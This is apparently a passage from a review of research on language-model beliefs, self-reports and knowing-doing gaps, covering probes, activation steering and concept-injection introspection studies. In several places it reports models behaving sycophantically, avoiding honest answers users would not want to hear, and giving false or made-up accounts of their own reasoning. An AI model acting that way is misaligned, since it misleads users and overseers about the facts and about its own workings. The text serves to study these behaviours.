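Here $a=1$ means yes, and $\text{logit}(p)$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds (earlier sections used "logit" for the score a model gives a token). Each case has its own $z$, shared by all 16 prompts, and each prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, shared by all cases. The number $\beta$, which must be positive, determines how sharply the model switches from no to yes as its belief rises. The switch happens where $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta$. A stated probability varies at random around $z$ itself.

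Suppose a model believes to degree 0.6 that a player called Jamie is a werewolf. Asked for a probability, it might say 0.55 one time and 0.65 another. For its decisions, take $\beta = 3$. Since $\text{logit}(0.6)$ is about 0.41, the formula gives:

| Question | Switching point | $\alpha$ | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to eliminate Jamie? | 0.5 | 0 | 77% |
| Accept a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1, if the model follows the payoffs | 0.33 | 2.08 | 96% |
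| Accept the same bet, if the model is wary of betting | 0.7 | −2.54 | 21% |

The wary model usually refuses a bet that would gain it 0.8 points on average. This refusal is consistent with a 60% belief combined with a bias against betting, though it may look like evidence that the model lacks that belief. If the bias is the same in every case, an observer can still use $z$ to predict which bets the model will accept.

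The test is meaningful only if a higher $z$ must always make yes more likely. If the rule for each prompt could be anything, one number could reproduce any set of answers, however incoherent. For example, sixteen yes-or-no answers can be written as the binary digits of a single number, such as 0.1011001110001011, and the answer to each prompt could then depend on a different digit. The requirement excludes such codes and makes it reasonable to call $z$ a degree of belief.

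### How well the number predicts

The researchers fitted the rules on part of the data. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly. For yes-or-no answers, concordance equals the AUC.

Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine models and much lower for the weakest, and it broadly rose with general capability. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the other 15 answers combined. A developer can therefore often learn what such a model will decide by asking it for a single probability.

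The predictions also transferred to new wordings and subjects. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate rules with one rule that took the instructed switching point as given. They fitted it on two of the three wordings, or two of the three subjects, and tested it on the third. For the most capable models, the AUC stayed close to 1 even when both the wording and the subject were new, so a rule fitted on decisions about kidney patients and Werewolf players could predict decisions about survey experiments. Weaker models were much less predictable in this test.

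Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which Wilder co-wrote. They reasoned that if a stated probability fully captures a model's belief, the model's decision should add no information about the truth. They asked four models for a diagnosis and, separately, for its probability. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decision did add information. Combining it with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The models' decisions therefore revealed slightly more than their stated probabilities, a behavioural counterpart to the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*.

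### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in someone's choice when only the wording changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment, people choose how to respond to a disease that threatens 600 lives. They tend to prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same certain outcome is worded as 400 people dying, people tend to prefer the gamble.

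Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found large framing effects in models that answered without reasoning first. Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84% of the time when the options were worded as gains and 5% when they were worded as losses. Across the six models, the gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. It usually shrank when models could read more about the options. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 62 points to 4, but for GPT-4o-mini it ended slightly larger than it began. Most of the extra information also favoured the safe option, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the models recognised that the two wordings described the same options. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. They chose one of the options 4.3% of the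 time in the first version and 68.8% in the second.

These results are weaker evidence against a stable belief than they look. A model can know that saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400 and still respond differently to the two descriptions. In the formula, the wording would then change $\alpha$, the model's readiness to choose an option, but not $z$. Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. In the strongest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, such differences largely disappeared. Reasoning may partly explain this, since all 16 prompts told the model to reason first. Ge and colleagues, whom Chandramouli and Gernand cite, compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to framing but reasoning models were not.

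Leading questions are a bigger problem, because they can change what a model says the facts are. *FramingQA* (2026) tested questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics that presupposed either the correct answer or a wrong one. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact, even though they were given the same evidence. None of the 16 prompts in the belief experiment presupposed an answer, so its high scores don't show that a model's degree of belief would stay the same if the question were leading.

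### Sixteen doctors, one patient

Every prompt in Smolin and Wilder's experiment contained the full description of the case, so the answers might agree only because they were based on the same facts. A model might compute each answer separately from the patient's age and blood pressure, with no common internal state. Similarly, if sixteen doctors who never met received the same patient files and each answered only one of the questions, they would mostly agree on which patients looked ill. One number per patient would then predict their answers fairly well, even though there was no single belief behind them.

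Some of the paper's checks make this less likely. If the answers came from separate computations that weighed the evidence differently, a second hidden number should improve the predictions. A second number and a more flexible rule each made almost no difference. The researchers also tested whether a decision contained information about the truth that $z$ lacked, as sixteen doctors' decisions probably would if each doctor had noticed something different. For capable models, this leftover information averaged below 5% in relative terms. However, the researchers inferred $z$ from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested, which makes the leftover smaller. Both checks are also compatible with separate computations that weigh the evidence in the same way.

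A more direct approach is to keep the case fixed and vary the model's reasoning about it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per subject five times, without settling on a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. In a second experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

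So the agreement doesn't come entirely from the case. When a model's reasoning happens to make Jamie look guilty, its stated probability and its votes tend to move together. But that reasoning is part of the input for each answer, just as the case is. The doctors' answers would also move together if they all read the same colleague's notes. The experiment shows that a model's conclusions can change as it reasons and that the change affects several kinds of answer, but not that the model holds anything beyond what the text provides.

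Another control, like the one Ashuach and colleagues used on probes, would be to infer $z$ from one model's answers and use it to predict another model's. If $z$ predicted both models' answers equally well, it might mostly describe how the case looks to any competent reader, although the two models could also hold the same belief.

An interpretationist, who judges beliefs by how well they explain behaviour, would say that the objection sets too high a standard for belief. Beliefs about a patient should depend on the patient, so that dependence shouldn't count against them. On this view, if one degree of belief predicts sixteen kinds of answer, including kinds the observer has never seen, then the model has the belief, however it produces the answers. This reply also seems to imply that the group of doctors has a belief of its own, which is awkward. Some interpretationists would accept that,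 since people say that a committee believes something.

It is still an open question whether these systems meet the stricter standard of intrinsic cognition. The number $z$ is part of the observer's statistical model, and nobody has located it in the systems' activations or tested whether changing it there would change all the answers to match. Smolin and Wilder argue that a behavioural description helps researchers know what to look for inside a language model. They also concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

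### Personality questionnaires

Models' answers to questions about their own character are much worse at predicting what they do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models standard questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made the answers steadier for five of the six traits. It also made the traits correlate much as they do in people, so models that called themselves conscientious also reported more self-regulation.

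The researchers then tested the behaviour of 12 assistant models. For example, they measured risk-taking with a card game, and sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy.

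Matching people is a questionable standard, since a model's traits could be related to its behaviour in a regular way that differs from the human one. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, avoided this problem by testing each statement against behaviour that directly expressed it. They reworded questionnaire items as statements about giving advice, such as recommending that people think before acting. They built over 2,000 realistic dilemmas from these statements, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking at once.

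All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in dilemmas that divided human raters. This comparison is a little unfair, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the researchers made the impulsive option. The models' rankings are better evidence, and those that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, agreeing more strongly with a statement didn't reliably go with giving advice that fitted it, and for several traits the relation was negative.

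### Intentions instead of traits

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Someone who is generally cautious may still drive too fast. Stated intentions about a specific action predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their general traits and also about their attitudes and intentions for a particular task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game.

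When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these specific self-reports had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, leaving out a test of implicit bias. That is close to the human figure. The best correlations for the Big Five traits were no higher than 0.07. The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
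|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The models still described their intentions about sycophancy in much the same way in both arrangements, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was absent. Apparently the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour, as a hint in a prompt might. Kocielnik and colleagues call this context priming and contrast it with a common cause, in which something stable in the model produces both the self-report and the behaviour. Honesty is their best candidate for a common cause. Implicit bias is a stranger candidate, because in both arrangements the models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes in a given condition reliably produced more of them.

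Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A Qwen model of the same size had been the one clear exception in *The Personality Illusion*, with 82% of its links in the same direction as in humans. That result may not reflect a stable character either. Detailed personas made the models' self-reports steadier but didn't restore the link with behaviour.

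### Why beliefs about a case cohere when traits don't

Part of the difference comes from the prompts. In the belief experiment, a question about a patient and a decision about the same patient share a page of evidence, which can explain much of the consistency between the model's answers. A questionnaire about agreeableness and a moral dilemma share almost nothing, so a model would need a stable disposition that affects its behaviour, and some way of reporting it, to answer them consistently. The personality research therefore tests a more demanding kind of coherence than the belief research does.

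Prediction also depends on how much the cases vary. Smolin and Wilder compared hundreds of cases, from healthy patients to very ill ones, so there were large differences to predict. Many of the personality studies instead compare a model with itself under slightly different settings. If the model rates its agreeableness nearly the same each time, that rating can't predict when it will give in to a user, even if the rating is accurate.

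Training may also affect factual estimates and self-descriptions differently. A model that tracks how likely a disease is can use that estimate in probabilities, advice and bets, and will do better at all of them. But a model can learn to describe itself as calm and agreeable from what people say about good assistants, without using anything that governs its behaviour. Haiku's false account of how it adds numbers probably had a similar origin. Nobody has tested this explanation for personality, but it would account for self-descriptions that are stable but uninformative.

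If it is right, a model's behaviour could be quite regular even where its self-descriptions are useless. Studies of preferences give this some support. Gu, Wang and Han (*Alignment Revisited*, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorsed with their choices in specific scenarios. For instance, they asked a model whether it should avoid gender stereotypes, then had it choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. The probability of following a principle differed between the two kinds of question by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

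Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. One general question asked whether people value looks over money in a partner, while the matching scenario told the model to choose a partner as a character called Peter. A model could answer these differently without being inconsistent. The size of the gap also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models answer neutrally about their general values brought those values much closer to their forced choices in scenarios. Letting them answer neutrally in the scenarios reduced the correlation between stated values and scenario choices to about zero or below, because many models then kept choosing the neutral option.

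Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a choice in an imaginary scenario is still only a stated preference, because it has no consequences. They had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring task A to B, B to C, and C to A. The models also ranked different kinds of question similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models. Much of this regularity therefore seems common to current chatbots, and is weak evidence of any one model's individual character.

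## Knowing the right action and not taking it

Smolin and Wilder could often predict a capable model's decision from the probability it stated. In other experiments, a model's activations or statements contained the information needed for the right action, but the model did something else. Researchers call this a knowledge-action, belief-action or knowing-doing gap.

### Four hundred patients

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need help. Their prompt described the model as an assistant to a programme of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its task in each of 400 short cases was to identify any clinical hazard and recommend a response, such as calling an ambulance or contacting a doctor. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those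 contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or two drugs that interact. The other 200 were real patient messages, with only 12 hazards among them.

The model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

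That subtraction mixes two measures. Unlike an AUC, a detection rate depends on a threshold, so a badly placed threshold can hide a good ranking, as it did in the model that always answered YES. A fair comparison would use the same measure for the model and the probe. Researchers could ask the model for a yes-or-no verdict and compare the AUC of its logit margin with the probe's AUC. Or they could set the probe's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model, then compare detection rates.

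The paper's other figures allow a rough comparison of detection rates. The probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. It therefore detected at least 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%, and raised at most 15 false alarms. So the probe did better than the model's answers.

But the 45.1% detection rate understates how many hazards the model flagged. The researchers counted a hazard as flagged only if the reply contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor". The model often addressed the care coordinator instead of the patient, with advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the list didn't cover. A refined list raised the rate to 72.9%, so at least 40 of the 79 apparent misses came from the way the researchers counted. Also, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, where telling someone to call a doctor may not be the right response.

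The probe's success may owe little to any medical reasoning by the model. At the earliest layer, where the model has done hardly any processing, a probe already had an AUC of 0.96 and made only 18 errors. These probes average the activations over all the words in the prompt, so at that layer a probe can do little more than detect which words are there. The probe may also have picked up on who wrote each case, because the physician wrote 92% of the hazards but only 27% of the harmless cases. A classifier that recognised the physician's cases and called them all hazardous would be right 80% of the time. It would still make 80 errors, compared with the probe's 15, so authorship can't be the whole explanation. But without a baseline that uses only the text, it is hard to say how much of the probe's 0.982 AUC reflects anything that Qwen worked out.

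### Attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by editing activations. A useful edit would correct many misses and lose few of the hazards that the model had already detected:

| Edit | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
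| Qwen: fix the level of 20 hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B routes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. Oddly, the best setting for the hazard concepts was off, and switching off random concepts corrected even more missed hazards. The edits seem to have disturbed the model in general without adding information about hazards. Nearly all the concepts had values close to zero before the edits, so they probably contributed little to the model's answers.

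The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They held the top 20 at their average level in detected hazards, then at twice that level, and no answer changed between hazard and harmless. They suggest that later layers compensated. But holding random features fixed changed nothing either, and they had trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases, so the edits may have been too weak.

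The pushes at layers 22 and 23 used almost the same method. In both, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards and added it at the last token. A weak push corrected no more misses than it lost detections, and a push of the same size in a random direction did about as well. A strong push corrected 19 misses and lost 4 detections. The researchers didn't test a random direction at that strength, but at half the strength a random push lost more detections than it corrected misses, so the direction itself probably had some effect.

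Basu and colleagues conclude that there may be fundamental limits to correcting a model by editing its activations. Their results don't establish this, because the edits to Qwen pushed along the direction that separates hazards the model detected from hazards it missed, and none pushed along the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases. The two directions are only moderately aligned (a cosine of 0.50, where 1 would be identical). The counts also leave out the harmless cases, so if an edit made the model recommend a doctor to everyone, they would include the many misses it corrected but not the false alarms it raised.

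### An agent that walks into walls

Unlike the triage model, which gave a single answer to each case, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment, so researchers can compare its moves with its statements about its surroundings. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B navigate a small maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, choosing one of four directions at each step.

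In three cases where the model walked into a wall, the researchers gave it the same maze separately and asked whether that direction was blocked. It correctly answered yes each time. The question may have prompted a check that the model hadn't made when it moved, so these cases show that it could work out that the way was blocked, but not that it had done so before moving.

They also measured the gap over 3,194 moves. Probes estimated where the model took itself to be and whether it had the key and the door was open. From the moves it usually made, the researchers inferred how much it valued each position. The gap is then the value it gave up by not choosing the best move, given its own apparent beliefs:

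$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[v(s,a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[v(s,a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the decoded belief about the situation $s$, $a$ is the model's move, and $v(s,a)$ is the value of the position that $a$ leads to from $s$. In the paper's worked example, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up 3.95, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% on whether the model held the key, and from 34.8% to 13.1% on the exact location. A more precise representation of the maze therefore doesn't explain the better moves. Perhaps by the end of its reasoning the model had chosen a move and no longer needed to represent its position at the tokens the probe read.

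The gap is only as reliable as the estimated values, which were poor for moves made without reasoning. They predicted 29.2% of new moves in that condition, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Accuracy rose to 45.2% for moves made after reasoning. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gap may have narrowed partly because moves made after reasoning were easier to explain.

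Okcu and colleagues have better evidence from the reasoning itself. In the decisions they followed most closely, the model's preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned. They repeatedly asked it about nearby walls, the key and the door, and at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. Most of the changes therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about these facts.

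### Playing against a known opponent

The best action is easier to identify in a game with stated payoffs than in a maze, where researchers have to infer what the model wants. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play games in which each player picks A or B and the payoffs depend on both picks. The opponent picked A with a fixed probability, which the model had to estimate from earlier rounds. The researchers used a probe to decode this estimate and worked out the best reply to it, which would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

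The 95% figure makes the loss seem larger than it is, because it comes from comparing a definite choice with the model's probabilities for A and B. A model that gave the best action a probability of 0.9 would still count as earning less. A better measure of the loss is that Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. Acting on the decoded estimate would have captured 96.2% of the improvement still available.

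Some of that loss may have nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random, so in about half of the games one action was better whatever the opponent did. A player can find that action just by comparing the payoffs, so losing points in those games doesn't involve failing to use a belief about the opponent. The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the best reply, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best reply, the probability they gave B was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first didn't remove the preference for A.

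Pushing activations towards a different estimate of the opponent moved the models' play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Stating the decoded estimate in the prompt changed their play more and reduced their preference for A, but didn't reliably raise their scores. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and play mostly disappeared with two actions but returned with three.

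A model can also act well even when probes recover little of the relevant information from it. In one version of the game, the model had to use two payoff tables to work out which of two types its opponent was. Probes were least accurate in this version, yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest it may have chosen directly from the payoffs and earlier rounds without representing the opponent's type.

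### Calling a tool when it is needed

Agents with tools such as a calculator or a search engine have to judge when they need one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined need separately for each model. A model needed a tool for a question if it answered wrongly at least once in ten attempts without the tool. By this standard, four models of three to eight billion parameters wrongly decided whether to use the tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

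Not all of these decisions are clear mistakes. Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic came from using the calculator for sums it could do alone, which is slow but sensible. On 39% of the problems, Llama 3.2 3B needed the calculator and didn't use it, which is a clearer failure.

The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles at the last token, in the late layers that determine the next word. Pushing activations along the "call" direction corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions in the two models tested. The researchers also tried forcing a call when the "need" probe predicted need and blocking it otherwise. This reduced mismatches between needing the tool and calling it from 41.58% to 9.42% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and from 30.49% to 19.92% on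 factual questions.

The "need" signal is informative, and the "call" direction controls the call. These results don't rule out that the "need" signal also influences the call, because Cheng and colleagues never pushed along the "need" direction. They argue that such a test would be meaningless, since no output faithfully shows a model's inner judgement. But tool calls are visible, so the test could show whether pushing along the "need" direction changes them, which is the relevant question.

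### Why the right information might not produce the right action

The triage probe may read a state that Qwen does not use to decide whether to raise an alarm. To confirm this, researchers would have to change that state strongly enough to alter what probes read in later layers, and find that the action stays the same. They would also have to show that changing some other state does alter the action, since otherwise the method might be too weak. In a related test in the maze, Okcu and colleagues pushed activations along a direction associated with a particular move. This produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Copying the whole state of up to twelve tokens from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

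Another possibility is that the state is right and normally governs the action, but in some cases doesn't reach the decision. If so, blocking the connection between the state and the decision should cause errors in cases that the model usually gets right, and strengthening it should correct cases that the model gets wrong, without causing false alarms elsewhere. None of these studies tested this. Cheng and colleagues supplied the connection themselves when they forced or blocked a tool call, so the improvement shows what a working connection could achieve, but not that a broken one caused the errors.

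The information may also reach the decision, but the model may have a poor rule for turning it into an action. The rule might have too high a threshold, favour the letter A or compare payoffs badly. If so, correcting the rule while leaving the state unchanged should correct the action, and supplying the right state in the prompt should not be enough. The games fit this explanation best, because the models didn't reliably earn more when the prompt stated the decoded estimate. For triage, the simplest test would be to change the model's readiness to raise an alarm by one fixed amount and see whether its accuracy rises across hazardous and harmless cases combined.

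Sobotka and colleagues argue that it makes little difference whether the probe reads the wrong state or the right state isn't routed to the decision. If an accurate estimate is available to the model and its action doesn't reflect it, the model has failed to use what it had. That is reasonable if the goal is a better player, but the difference matters more to whether the model believes anything. A state that never drives behaviour is merely decodable, while one that normally does is like the belief of a person who knows the shop is shut on Sundays and occasionally walks there anyway.

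### What reasoning repairs and what it leaves

Reasoning before acting sometimes appears to close the gap. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which tools a task required, and separately had it attempt the task with tools available. They measured the gap as the percentage of tasks on which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage on which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that required tools, the gap was 42.58 points (43.87 − 1.29) for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 points (4.31 − 2.35) for the version trained to reason.

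The reasoning version apparently called tools more readily whether or not it needed them. On tasks that required no tools, it avoided calling one only 19% of the time, compared with about 45% for the standard version. This tendency would improve its record on tasks that require tools even if it were no better at acting on its judgement. The two versions also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

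Other models still had large gaps after reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 44.51 points on tasks that required tools. On tasks that required no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised this more often with reasoning, but the share of tasks on which it recognised this and called a tool anyway also rose, from 23% to 42%. On tasks that required tools for only some steps, GPT-5.5 judged correctly but acted wrongly 57% of the time.

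The text a model writes while reasoning does strongly affect what it does next. In the maze, Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS and added an unsupported claim that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

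The text a model has already written can make its actions consistent without making them right. Cheng and colleagues had models say whether they needed a tool before answering. Most models then largely acted as they had said, but their statements correlated weakly at best with whether they needed the tool (between −0.04 and 0.23). Llama 3.1 8B said it didn't need to search for any of the 817 factual questions and made no searches, although it had got 228 of them wrong at least once without help.

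## Whether models can report a thought placed inside them

Cheng and colleagues could check what models said about needing a tool because they knew which questions each model got wrong without one. Most of a model's statements about itself are harder to check. If a chatbot says it is thinking about the sea, its activations may represent the sea, or it may only be imitating people who have written about their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first published in 2025) avoided this problem by putting the activation pattern for a concept he had chosen into a Claude model and asking whether it noticed anything.

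### How concept injection works

The procedure for a concept such as bread goes like this:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. This removes what all such requests have in common and leaves a vector $v$ for bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it.
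4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, add the vector to the activations $h$ at one layer, with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

5. Run the same conversation without the injection and compare the replies.

The prompt is identical in both runs, so the injection must explain any consistent difference in how the replies begin. The researcher also knows which concept was injected and can therefore mark the model's answer right or wrong. The main uncertainty is whether the vector represents only "bread" in the model, which Lindsey admits is hard to establish.

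A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, named the right concept, and reported noticing a thought before it mentioned the concept. The order matters because a model that mentions the concept first could infer the injection by reading its own words, as any user could. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 began to deny any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the sentence, and then changed its answer.

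### How often models notice

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Lindsey found these settings by trying many, so the figure is somewhat inflated. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the replies incoherent. Sometimes the concept affected the reply even though the model denied noticing it. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

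Two teams repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a team that included Lindsey, used 500. The table gives the rates:

| Model | Says yes after an injection | Also names the concept | Says yes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
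| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Lindsey) | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, less prone to refuse (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies, and their figures come from whichever layer gave the highest rate. For the last row, Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. They suspected that chat training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, and the rise from 10.8% to 63.8% supports this.

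The last column matters as much as the others. Before chat training, Gemma said yes about 40% of the time with or without an injection, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. Macar and colleagues traced when this ability emerged in another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The model first distinguished injection from no injection after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but training on the better answers alone did not have this effect.

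### What should count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause it. They asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, so they judged the account to be mimicry. But they accept as introspective a case in which Gemini correctly inferred from the style of its own replies that its temperature (its randomness setting) was low.

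Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like reading a thermometer. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the reading when you wake, you can correctly say you have a fever, but you haven't introspected. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiment, four models nearly always called their sampling temperature high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a "factual" one, regardless of the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models.

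But temperature is a poor test of access to inner states. It acts after the model has computed its scores, so the model can learn about it only from the words the program draws, which everyone else can read too. All the models also did no better than chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. The example explains the stricter definition well, but it couldn't have shown that a model meets that definition.

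Lindsey's own definition has four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true. Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails here.
- **Grounding:** a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a language model because training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality:** the state affects the report without going through the model's earlier output. This excludes the temperature case.
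- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the report comes from that representation.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. An injection of "love" might make a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" only because that word has become more probable. The experiment therefore starts with a yes-or-no question. Making "love" more probable doesn't by itself produce the word "yes", so something in the model apparently has to detect that the pattern is out of place. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and says he did not find the representation itself.

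### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use than the injection experiment, because it tests whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else wrote for it. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread" on its behalf. When he asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it made up a reason.

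Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the answer. So the model apparently compares the answer with earlier activations, which contain a prediction of what it was about to say. This does use an earlier internal state, but in normal use those activations indicate only what the model would probably have said, not what it did say. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. It peaked at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts did, which suggests that models use separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

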